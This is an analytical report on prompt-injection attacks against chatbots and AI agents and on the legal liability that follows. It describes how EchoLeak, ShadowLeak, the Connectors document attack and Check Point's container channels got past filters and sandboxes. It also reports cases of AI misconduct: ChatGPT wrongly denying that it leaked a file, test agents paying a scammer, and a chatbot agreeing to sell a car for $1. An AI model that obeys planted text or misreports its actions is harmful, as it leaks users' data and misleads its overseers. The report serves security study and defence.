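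Two of Willison's conditions, private data and text from a stranger, were clearly present. The demonstration did not show the assistant silently sending data anywhere. To get anything, the attacker would have needed the customer to fall for the message and hand over the information. That makes the flaw less serious than one that lets an attacker steal the contents of an inbox unnoticed, but a convincing request for a bank login is still serious.

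bunq already had filters meant to catch planted instructions. They failed because the description looked much like ordinary transaction data when examined by itself and became harmful only when the model read it as part of a customer's request. Willison distrusts such filters in general and calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker who could make twenty attempts against a filter that stopped 95% of them would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming that each attempt had the same independent chance.

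Blue41 and bunq discussed several repairs, including withholding descriptions the assistant did not need, separating data from instructions more clearly and restricting links in the assistant's answers. They then tested the measures bunq had put in place and found that these resolved the problem. The account comes from Blue41, which has an interest in advertising its work, but the company is unlikely to have exaggerated a harmless quirk, because bunq helped test the repair.

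Withholding the description is the most direct of these repairs because it removes the stranger's text altogether. But a customer who asks which payment was for the electricity bill needs the assistant to read descriptions, so the bank can leave them out only for some questions.

### EchoLeak and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Microsoft's office programs and can read the emails and files that its user can read. In January 2025, the company Aim Security found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot disclose this data. Its researchers named the attack EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it in *EchoLeak*.

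The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The leak happened only when the victim asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieved the stranger's email along with internal material and based its answer on both.

Microsoft already had defenses against this kind of attack. One filter looked for planted instructions, another removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limited which sites the browser could contact when displaying an answer. Aim Security got past all three. The link filter and the browser rule were both meant to stop data from leaving, and the browser rule failed because it exempted one of Microsoft's own services.

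According to Cybersecurity Dive, the default settings had left most organisations at risk until shortly before the disclosure. The data Copilot could reach could include chat histories, stored documents and Microsoft Teams conversations. Microsoft took about four months to fix the flaw. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that the company had a fix ready by April but delayed it after its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It thanked Aim Security for a report that let it act "before our customers were impacted".

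Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak as a weapon, and on the day of its disclosure Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate it when they call it the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a production system. Its main novelty seems to have been that it needed no click, whereas in the earlier attacks the data left when the user clicked a link.

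Copilot still had flaws after this route was closed. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a flaw, discovered by the security company Varonis, that could have exposed emails and authentication codes. Another such summary, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), reports that Varonis found another flaw, which Microsoft patched in August 2026. Both attacks used a specially made link, whereas EchoLeak used an email that Copilot read.

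### A shared document, an inbox and a web search

ChatGPT originally had little information about its users beyond what they typed, until OpenAI added Connectors, a feature that lets people link it to services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* gives the example of an employee who asks ChatGPT about a company policy instead of searching through the manuals.

In August 2025 Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat showed at the Black Hat security conference that one shared document could turn this feature against its user. OODA Loop reports that they extracted API keys, which are passwords that programs use, from a Google Drive account set up for the demonstration. The attack needed no break-in, because many people can share a file with a colleague or customer without arousing suspicion. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access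 data* describes the result as a proof of concept.

Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, responded that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". Agentic systems are assistants that take actions. He is right if "secure" means that no planted text can mislead the model. But an assistant that lacks one of Willison's three features can be safe from this kind of theft even though its model is as easily misled as any other.

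Deep Research, which OpenAI introduced in February 2025, is a ChatGPT agent that searches the web or a user's own documents and writes a long report. The security company Radware found a flaw, which it named ShadowLeak, that meant an email could make the agent send personal information from a linked Gmail account to an outside address. Radware's researchers tested the flaw by emailing themselves, according to Insurance Journal.

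In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company whose employee used Deep Research would have found no trace of the theft on its own network. In EchoLeak, the victim's own browser or office program made the request that carried the data out. Radware (2025) called ShadowLeak the first purely server-side leak of its kind, which is a narrower and more plausible claim than the one its headline suggests.

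Radware reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025, and Bugcrowd passed it to OpenAI the next day. Paganini's *ShadowLeak* reproduces Radware's timeline, in which OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and marked it as resolved on 3 September, which many accounts give as the date of the repair. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Record, in *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, that the company welcomed such research because "it helps us improve".

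*HackedGPT*, which the security company Tenable published in November 2025, examined attacks through web pages. Tenable's researchers built their own blogs and sites, then asked ChatGPT ordinary questions that would lead it to them. In one test, the user did not name a site. ChatGPT found Tenable's page when it searched the web for an answer, and the text on the page changed its reply.

OpenAI had tried to keep strangers' text away from private data. When ChatGPT opened a web page, a separate model read it, without access to the user's memories, which are facts ChatGPT saves between conversations. Tenable found this separate model very easy to mislead. That model had no information about the user to reveal, but its answer became part of the main conversation, so a stranger's text could still influence the main model, which had access to the memories.

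Tenable counted seven vulnerabilities and techniques, which were components of attacks rather than separate thefts. Three got instructions to a model, one bypassed a check on unsafe links, and the other three passed the instructions on, hid them from the user or made them last into later conversations. Tenable combined them into four demonstrations, one of which involved a phishing link rather than data theft.

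Tenable did most of its research on ChatGPT 4o, and OpenAI worked with Tenable to fix some of the flaws. Several of the attacks still worked in ChatGPT 5 when Tenable published its report. By contrast, Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak and OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak before the public heard about them. Hackread's *New ChatGPT Vulnerabilities Let Hackers Steal Data, Hijack Memory* names Moshe Bernstein and Liv Matan as the main researchers.

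### Two ways out that looked closed

ChatGPT can also write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs the code in a container, a sealed-off environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct access to the internet. In principle, the code could handle private files but not send them anywhere.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that a background network function could still reach outside ChatGPT's sealed environment. The researchers used it to send out the contents of a conversation. They built a version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor and gave it a file of laboratory results containing a patient's name. Their server received the name and the chatbot's medical assessment. ChatGPT normally asks the user to approve a transfer to an outside service, but no warning appeared.

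When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the file anywhere, it said it had not. Its answer was based on the assumption that the container could not send data out, so it did not count what happened as a transfer. Asking a chatbot whether it has leaked something is therefore not a reliable way to find out. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished fixing the problem on 20 February 2026.

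Check Point's attack required the victim to paste in a prompt written by a stranger, perhaps one advertised as a way to get better answers, or to use a custom GPT, a modified version of ChatGPT, that a stranger had built. It did not begin with an email or a web page. By the test that Brodt and colleagues use, the pasted prompt would count as indirect injection because the user is the victim, although it looks like direct injection because the user enters it.

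Check Point Research published a second finding, by its researcher Alexey Bukhteyev, on 8 September 2026. ChatGPT ran each account's code in a separate container, but OpenAI let all the containers fetch software packages from one internal service. A container could store information there that another account's container could read. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes the researchers comparing this to "a shared clipboard".

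An attacker could use the shared service to give a victim's session a task and collect the result using another ChatGPT account. In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's ordinary question and, in the same turn, fetched email data from their linked Gmail account for the attacker. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) says the victim had first pasted in a prompt, opened a shared conversation or used a custom GPT. The only visible sign was a label beside the reply, and medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) says it appeared after ChatGPT had read the data.

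Blocking the container's internet access would not have helped, because the data did not have to travel over the internet to the attacker's server. In Willison's third condition, "outside" has to mean outside the user's account, which includes other customers of the same service. An attacker caused this cross-user leak on purpose, unlike the mix-up of March 2023.

OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the internal service out of use. Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider", a term close in meaning to Hardy's "confused deputy".

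| Demonstration and finder | Product | Data at risk | When fixed | Exploitation seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Aim Security | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Emails, files and chats within Copilot's reach | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| Poisoned document, Zenity | ChatGPT Connectors | Files in a linked Google Drive | No confirmed date | None known |
| ShadowLeak, Radware | ChatGPT Deep Research | Linked Gmail account | Early August 2025, marked resolved on 3 September | None, according to The Record's report of Radware's reply |
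| Seven findings, Tenable | ChatGPT | Memories and chat history | Some by November 2025, others still open then | None known |
| Outbound channel, Check Point | ChatGPT's code container | Messages, uploaded files and the model's conclusions | 20 February 2026 | None known |
| Cross-account channel, Check Point | ChatGPT's code container | Conversations and linked apps such as Gmail | By September 2026 | None known |

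### How much does the lack of known victims show?

These cases all belong under "demonstrated" on the scale of evidence. Radware attacked its own inbox, Tenable built its own websites, and Zenity used a demonstration account. The repairs confirm the flaws were real but do not show that anyone lost data.

Some statements that nobody exploited a flaw are stronger evidence than others. Radware told reporters that it had seen no attacks using ShadowLeak, but it could not look inside OpenAI's servers, and it had said that the theft would leave no evidence on a customer's network. Microsoft was better able to detect attacks using EchoLeak because it ran Copilot, though it also had more to lose from finding a victim. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use of Check Point's outbound channel, and Security Arsenal, a security vendor's blog, says the same of the cross-account channel.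 Neither describes a search likely to have found any.

A victim would also have had little reason to complain. Someone whose Instagram account disappears notices at once, but Maria still has her salary email after the stranger copies it. In EchoLeak, she might have seen at most what looked like a broken picture in an otherwise normal answer. If thieves had used one of these flaws carefully against a few people, the public record might look the same as it does now.

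There are also reasons to think that few criminals exploited these flaws. A criminal would have had to find the flaw independently, or learn of it before it was fixed, and then get text to someone who had linked the right service and would ask the right sort of question. Ordinary phishing requires much less preparation. The companies that found these flaws sell security products, so they have a reason to stress how bad an attack could have been, yet none of them reported a theft from a real customer.

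EchoLeak remained open to attackers for about four months after Aim Security found it, and ShadowLeak for roughly seven weeks after Radware reported it, but both may have existed for some time before. After OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, Radware confirmed that its attack no longer worked. But it told SecurityWeek that "a fairly large threat surface" remained, because Deep Research could also read Outlook, Dropbox, Microsoft Teams and other services that hold strangers' text alongside private data.

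## Are criminals attacking chatbots, or mainly researchers?

Security researchers found EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the flaw in bunq's assistant, and nobody is known to have lost anything through them. Some security companies nevertheless argue that criminals have taken up the same methods. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes indirect prompt injection as "actively weaponized". The phrase could refer to attempts alone or to attacks that caused someone to lose money or data. There is fairly good evidence that criminals have tried the method, but very little that they have succeeded.

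### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

In an attack on AI, the attacker manipulates a chatbot or agent that someone else runs. In an attack with AI, a criminal uses a model to do things such as write phishing emails or search a company's servers for security holes, and the victim may not use AI at all. News reports often call both "AI attacks", but a rise in one is poor evidence of a rise in the other.

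Criminals were using AI to carry out attacks by late 2026. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. It said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before, but not new in kind. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case uncovered by the company Gambit Security, in which the agents also installed software on shopping sites to copy customers' card details. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data.

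In all of these, the attacker used AI as a tool. The security company Sophos (2026) concluded in its AI security report that AI was speeding up familiar attacks and that evidence of entirely new types remained limited. A criminal could also use one model to write text that misleads another, and that case would belong in both groups.

### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of the public web for planted instructions. The search used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion pages. It consists mostly of static pages such as blogs and forums, and leaves out most social media. Google's software first looked for phrases common in prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

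Most of Google's first matches came from articles about prompt injection that quoted examples of it. The genuine cases included pranks, requests that AI summaries add some extra context, and attempts to make assistants recommend a business or to keep AI agents off a site. Google found only a few injections aimed at stealing data, and the one it showed was a website author's experiment. Other pages told AI assistants to delete all the files on the reader's machine, but Google thought this was unlikely to work. Google also looked for the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025 and did not find many.

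Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year. But Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also didn't state whether it had counted pages or whole sites, or whether it had allowed for differences in snapshot size. Going from a snapshot of 2 billion pages to one of 3 billion could raise the count by more than 32% even if planted instructions had become no more common.

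The academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives a better idea of the scale. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for nearly 4,000 suspicious phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages were on only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

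If Google's method had found injections at the same rate, eight pages in a million, a full snapshot would contain perhaps 16,000 to 24,000 affected pages, only some of them malicious. A few site owners could change the total considerably, because a line in a site's template appears on every page that uses it. In the academic study, one wording appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts. Eight pages in a million is a small share, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered Google's findings and similar ones from the security company Forcepoint, described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

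Many of the people who planted these instructions were not attacking anyone. In the Common Crawl data, site operators planted 81% of the injections on their own sites, and visitors' comments accounted for only 2%. The researchers also gathered about 3,300 injections from two search services that scan internet-connected machines, which brought their total to 15,387. Of these, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common wording asked for random numbers, which would spoil a scraper's data but not steal from anyone. However, the 81% will include some injections from people with worse motives, such as the operators of scam sites.

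Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often the planted text worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing it, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the planted text up to 8% of the time. When the researchers preserved the page's structure, which helps a model tell a heading from a hidden comment, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

These rates apply to the injections that people had planted, many of which were crude. Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would probably have missed an instruction worded like ordinary text, as in the bunq demonstration. Neither study tried to measure losses. A page with a malicious instruction would count the same toward Google's 32% whether no agent ever visited it or a single visit emptied somebody's account.

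### Scams aimed at AI readers

Unit 42 used its own monitoring data to describe a scam advertisement and 12 other cases from live web pages. The advertisement offered "military glasses" at a fake discount, with invented customer comments. Its author had put 24 separate instructions in the page's code to get an AI system that screens advertisements to approve it. This is the article's best evidence of criminal intent, because the seller plainly wanted money and had put some effort into the attack. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had got past an ad checker in real use.

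The other 12 cases vary in seriousness. A fake betting site presented itself to AI tools as the official one, and another page tried to make agents sign up for a paid subscription. But the 12 also include a spa that wanted only favourable reviews, a personal site that asked AI recruiters to rate its owner highly, and a blog that asked AI readers to print the name of a vegetable five million times.

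Unit 42 graded these cases by what the author seemed to want, since it could seldom see whether an attack had worked. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as "critical" even if no agent with access to a database ever reads the page. Of the aims Unit 42 identified, 14.2% were to destroy data and 28.6% were to produce irrelevant output. Google had found similar destructive commands and thought most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking. The two companies seem to have found similar web pages, but Google interpreted them more cautiously. Like Google, Unit 42 gave percentages without a total.

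Unit 42's own article opens with a note asking AI agents not to follow the examples in it. A careless scan for prompt injections might well count that note as one, because it is an instruction to AI agents on a public web page.

Stronger evidence of criminal use appeared in July. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, another security company, had found two live scams aimed at AI agents. One was a fake documentation site for programmers. Its text said that any agent working on code had to buy a $3 licence key, payable to the scammer in cryptocurrency. The scammer also used the site to try to cheat human programmers. The other was a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text presenting the copy as the authoritative site.

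Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, testing it with 26 different models. The agent paid for the worthless key when it ran on four of them. Two models accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison. These results come from Zscaler's test environment, and Mascellino doesn't mention any real customer's agent paying. The two scams count as "exploited in the wild" on the scale of evidence used for the earlier cases, even without a known victim.

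### Tools for sale and emails in circulation

In July 2026 Proofpoint, which sells protection against email attacks, reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were offering tools for indirect prompt injection, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Calendar invitations may suit attackers particularly well, because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts, and an assistant that summarises the week's meetings will then read them.

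Proofpoint published samples of the tools' output, so at least some of the sellers had a product. The samples do not show that any assistant obeyed the instructions, and Proofpoint thought it debatable whether an AI agent would process the hidden text in one PDF as the seller intended. Proofpoint also did not report how many people had subscribed.

A criminal who pays $150 a month for such a tool and uses it for a scam like the $3 licence key would need 50 payments a month to cover the subscription. If one agent in a hundred obeys, that means 5,000 visits from agents able to spend money, which may be hard to get. If the target is a company's accounts department, one success could cover years of subscriptions. Without a success rate and a typical haul, neither the price nor a growing number of attempts shows whether these attacks are profitable.

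Proofpoint, a security company, wrote that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation. It suggested that criminals had little reason to change their methods while targeting people remained "highly effective". It also warned that a change may be close, but its doubts deserve more weight because a company that sells security gains nothing by playing down a threat.

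Sophos' *AI in the underground* also found that criminal forums mainly discuss using AI for crime. Members were selling access to ChatGPT and Claude, voice bots for telephone fraud, and malware advertised as AI-enabled. Advertisements seeking people skilled at writing prompts had increased since January 2026, though some came from criminals who wanted help using models, not attacking other people's. Sophos did not verify the sellers' claims and regarded many posts as marketing. Some forum members dismissed AI altogether, and others worried that it would put them out of work.

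By October, attackers were hiding instructions for AI assistants in real phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Barracuda analysed. Each email used a password-protected attachment as an ordinary lure for the recipient and contained hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might still describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox.

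This is better evidence of criminal use than a forum advertisement, because somebody sent the emails. It is also a modest use of prompt injection, since the attackers still needed a person to open the attachment and the hidden text was meant to make that more likely. A criminal who is already sending phishing emails can add such text with almost no extra effort, even if it seldom works, so this may be how most criminals first use prompt injection. Barracuda did not report how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino did not name any victims.

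### Thirty-six attacks, and how many victims?

A January 2026 paper by Brodt and colleagues argues that the threat has matured. They call prompts that behave like malware "promptware" and divide an attack into seven stages, from getting text into a model's context window to the final theft or damage. They apply this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. According to their abstract, at least 21 of these passed through four or more stages, which they take as proof that the threat is "not merely theoretical".

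The paper is inconsistent about this figure. Its table of totals lists 13 attacks with four stages and nine with five, 22 in total. The introduction gives 15, which is correct only for attacks from 2025 onwards. The difference between 21 and 22 hardly matters, but neither is a count of real incidents. The stages measure how elaborate an attack was, and a researcher using a test account can complete all of them without hurting anyone.

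Judging by the paper's descriptions, 35 of the 36 entries are demonstrations, among them EchoLeak and the 2023 work on Bing Chat by Greshake and colleagues. The exception is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024 somebody talked it into handing over $47,000, which Brodt and colleagues call the first real-world financial impact of promptware. But Freysa was a public game in which players paid to send it messages, and the money in the wallet was the prize for persuading it to break its rules.

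Freysa, the only entry in which money changed hands, also passed through only three stages, so it is not among the 21. None of those more elaborate attacks has a known victim.

The paper shows that researchers' attacks have become more complex. None of its three cases from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since then did. The increase from 58% to 71% between the last two periods is small for samples of this size, and the authors chose prominent cases rather than a random sample. Part of the change is because assistants can now do more. Seven of the 21 most recent attacks were on coding assistants, which can run programs and often have access to passwords.

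Criminals as well as engineers can learn from published demonstrations, so a lot of research may be an early sign of crime to come. Google expects attacks to increase because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and criminals are automating their own work. That forecast is reasonable, but Google did not find many copies of the 2025 data-theft prompts, which suggests that as of early 2026 criminals had been slow to adopt what researchers published.

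### How far the published record can be trusted

Researchers announce their successful attacks, while criminals usually keep quiet. In July, for example, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days. Public records of AI incidents also have large gaps. Proofpoint's remark about where most reporting comes from therefore describes the reporting well but is a weaker guide to the attacks themselves.

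There is also a bias in the other direction. Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint, Zscaler, Barracuda, Forcepoint and Sophos all sell security products or services, so they have a reason to make an experiment sound like a campaign. Unit 42's article, for example, lists the Palo Alto products that protect against the attacks it describes. These companies' reports still deserve attention, because they can see emails and web traffic that academics can't. Google's incentives are mixed, because it sells AI systems as well as security and would not want customers to be afraid of AI agents.

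In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes a public challenge, with a prize, to email his assistant, Fiu, and make it reveal a file of secrets. The challenge reached the front page of Hacker News, and more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails. They posed as administrators, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages. Fiu had only a few lines of security instructions, but it never revealed the secrets.

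Those 6,000 emails were not independent attempts. If they had been, the result would suggest a true success rate below about one in 2,000. But one person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and after about 500 emails Fiu wrote in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. At first it also read the emails in batches, so a few obvious attacks made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks. Irarrázaval then changed the set-up so that it read each email afresh. An assistant at work would receive one malicious email among hundreds of ordinary ones, with no such warning.

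Fiu was also told not to reply to emails, although it was able to, which made it harder to attack than an assistant whose job is to answer. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection. Irarrázaval suspects that a smaller model would have done worse, which fits Zscaler's finding that some models paid the scammer and most did not.

Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that anyone can steal from an AI assistant with a clever email. The flaws in Microsoft's and OpenAI's products took specialists to find, while most people who emailed Fiu were presumably amateurs, as most criminals who buy a $150 tool would be. Failed attacks can still cost an assistant's owner money and disrupt its service. Processing the emails used more than $500 of paid model access, and Google suspended Fiu's email account for three days because the traffic looked like fraud.

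### Confirmed victims since July 2026

The Instagram takeovers of April and May remain the clearest case of mass harm through a chatbot. The best-documented later case with confirmed victims occurred in November at the German web hosting company Mittwald. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that intruders compromised 56 customer projects and went undetected for eight days. They got in through a flaw in the server customers use to connect their AI assistants to Mittwald's website management system.

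The confirmed attack exploited a fault in the software that connects AI assistants to Mittwald's systems. Nothing in Martin's report suggests that the intruders misled an assistant. It was not yet clear whether Mittwald or the developers of an open-source library had introduced the fault. Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, also thought the intruders had used AI, because only seconds passed between some steps that would take a person much longer. That remains unconfirmed, since an ordinary script can work that fast too and Mittwald offered no other evidence.

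Another report from November, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), describes how the security researcher HD Moore put nearly two million fake secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in prompts to widely used AI services. Each secret went to only one provider, so any attempt to use it would reveal where it had leaked. According to the report, Moore found that three providers had suffered breaches without knowing it. If so, intruders could also have read real customers' prompts, but they would have done it by breaking into a company rather than by deceiving a model.

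| Case and month of report (2026) | Did the attacker try to mislead an AI system? | Known loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scam sites found by Zscaler, July | Yes | None reported outside Zscaler's tests |
| Card thefts found by Gambit Security, September | None reported; AI agents carried out the attack | 600,000 card records from 27 companies |
| Breach reported in Spain, September | None reported; an AI agent allegedly carried out the attack | Access to personal data, under investigation |
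| Phishing emails found by Barracuda, October | Yes | None reported |
| Mittwald, November | None reported; the flaw was in an interface for assistants | 56 customer projects compromised |
| Moore's planted secrets, November | None reported | Fake secrets, and possibly real customers' prompts |

All the confirmed losses in the table came from cases that did not depend on misleading an AI system. Attackers tried to mislead one in other cases, but those have no known victims. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but prompt injection's low rank in OWASP's incident count is consistent with this pattern.

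Attempts to attack chatbots have therefore moved from research into real operations. Criminals have built scam sites for AI agents, sent emails with hidden instructions and offered tools for making more. It is still unproven that criminals have caused losses through prompt injection, because nobody appears to have publicly identified a person or company that lost money or data this way in the second half of 2026. The criminals known to have done serious damage through AI services got in through ordinary software faults, such as Meta's missing address check and the flaw in Mittwald's server.

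## Who is liable when a chatbot is exploited, and who has to be told?

A company may have to pay for what its chatbot tells a customer even when nobody has manipulated the chatbot. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a family death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel.

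Moffatt bought tickets there and back for C$1,640.36 and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused to pay it. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page. Moffatt then took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site.

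Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which applies when a company carelessly gives a customer wrong information and the customer reasonably relies on it and loses money. Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than another. Air Canada also cited the terms of its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy.

The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. It made two $10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favour, so its own figures support damages of $670.88.

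The ruling carries limited legal weight. In an email to fellow legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Moffatt consulted the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the wrong answer may have come from a script. But Rivers' reasoning would also apply to a language model, since he thought it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

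### Why the $1 car was different

Chris Bakke lost nothing by relying on the Watsonville chatbot's offer of a Tahoe for a dollar, so he had no claim like Moffatt's. He would have had to argue that the dealership had made a contract with him.

A chatbot is not a legal person, so it cannot make contracts for itself or act as anyone's legal agent. But a company can make contracts through a machine, as it does through a parking meter. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) illustrates this with an example from an American legal reference work. A man trains his dog to fetch beer from a shop, which sends him the bill. When the dog starts going without being sent, the man still has to pay, because the shopkeeper had no way of knowing that he hadn't sent it.

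Bakke had told the chatbot to agree with everything, so he could not reasonably think that its agreement expressed the dealership's wishes. Helms and colleagues, who are commercial lawyers, see "almost no chance" that a court would enforce such a deal. They are less sure about a customer who offers the sticker price, which the chatbot accepts. That would depend partly on whether the dealer had presented the chatbot as a way to buy a car. On their reasoning, a shop that deploys a chatbot to haggle, as Eve Sleep did, would very likely have to honour the prices the chatbot agrees to, unless the customer could see that it was malfunctioning.

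The California Supreme Court has let a car dealer cancel a contract even though the buyer was honest. In 1997 a newspaper's error led Lexus of Westminster to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995, $12,000 less than it asked a month later. Brian Donovan, unaware of the error, offered the advertised price, and the dealer refused. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001), the court held that the two sides had made a contract, because state law forbids dealers to refuse the price they advertise for a particular car. But it let the dealer cancel because the dealer had made the mistake in good faith and had not taken on the risk of it, and enforcing the price would have been unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Two justices dissented.

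Donovan's position was much stronger than Bakke's. He had a published advertisement and a statute on his side, he had acted in good faith, and his discount was about a third, while Bakke's was more than 99.99%. A dealer also has less to prove against a buyer like Bakke, who both knew of the mistake and caused it. In a 2007 decision that the legal research company Alexi quotes, a California appeal court explained that a party can cancel a contract by showing that the other side either knew of the mistake or caused it.

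Calling the chatbot's reply a mistake by the dealership is a little odd, since nobody there had formed any belief about the price. A court might prefer to hold that there was never a real offer. The buyer would not get the car either way. English law has a similar rule for wrong prices on websites. Oxford University Press' *When websites display the wrong price* explains that the rule covers customers who ought to have known of the mistake as well as those who did.

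A believable error is therefore more dangerous to a company than an absurd one. Helms and colleagues imagine an order-tracking chatbot that wrongly promises several customers free international shipping. A customer who bought a product because of that promise could argue that the purchase formed a contract. Even without a contract, a court might enforce the promise to avoid injustice, if the company should have expected customers to act on it.

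Disclaimers like the one on the Watsonville chats may help, but how much is uncertain. Helms and colleagues think a warning that customers must acknowledge before the chat begins could weaken later claims, and they recommend stating that the chatbot cannot bind the company. They add that such warnings might defeat the purpose of having a chatbot. Rivers was unsympathetic to expecting customers to check one part of a website against another, but his decision mentions no disclaimer, so he did not have to weigh one.

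### When the law requires a breach notice

When a chatbot failure exposes personal data, the company may also have to inform the authorities and the people affected. Under breach-notification laws, this duty depends on what happened to the data, and it makes little difference whether the cause was a chatbot, a stolen laptop or a faulty database. Meta's entry with the Maine Attorney General describes the Instagram takeovers only as "Other". The public form has no field for AI involvement, so anyone counting chatbot failures from such filings would have to read the attached letters.

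Meta also left blank the part of the form for the kinds of information the intruders acquired. It did not know what, if anything, they had seen, but still reported the 20,225 people as affected. A company can therefore end up filing a notice because intruders probably had access, even without evidence that they read or copied anything.

Many chatbot failures never trigger a duty to notify anyone. The $1 car incident and the leak of Bing Chat's system prompt involved no personal data. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak put a great deal of personal data at risk, but there were no known victims to notify. A company that finds no sign of misuse in its logs may have nothing to report.

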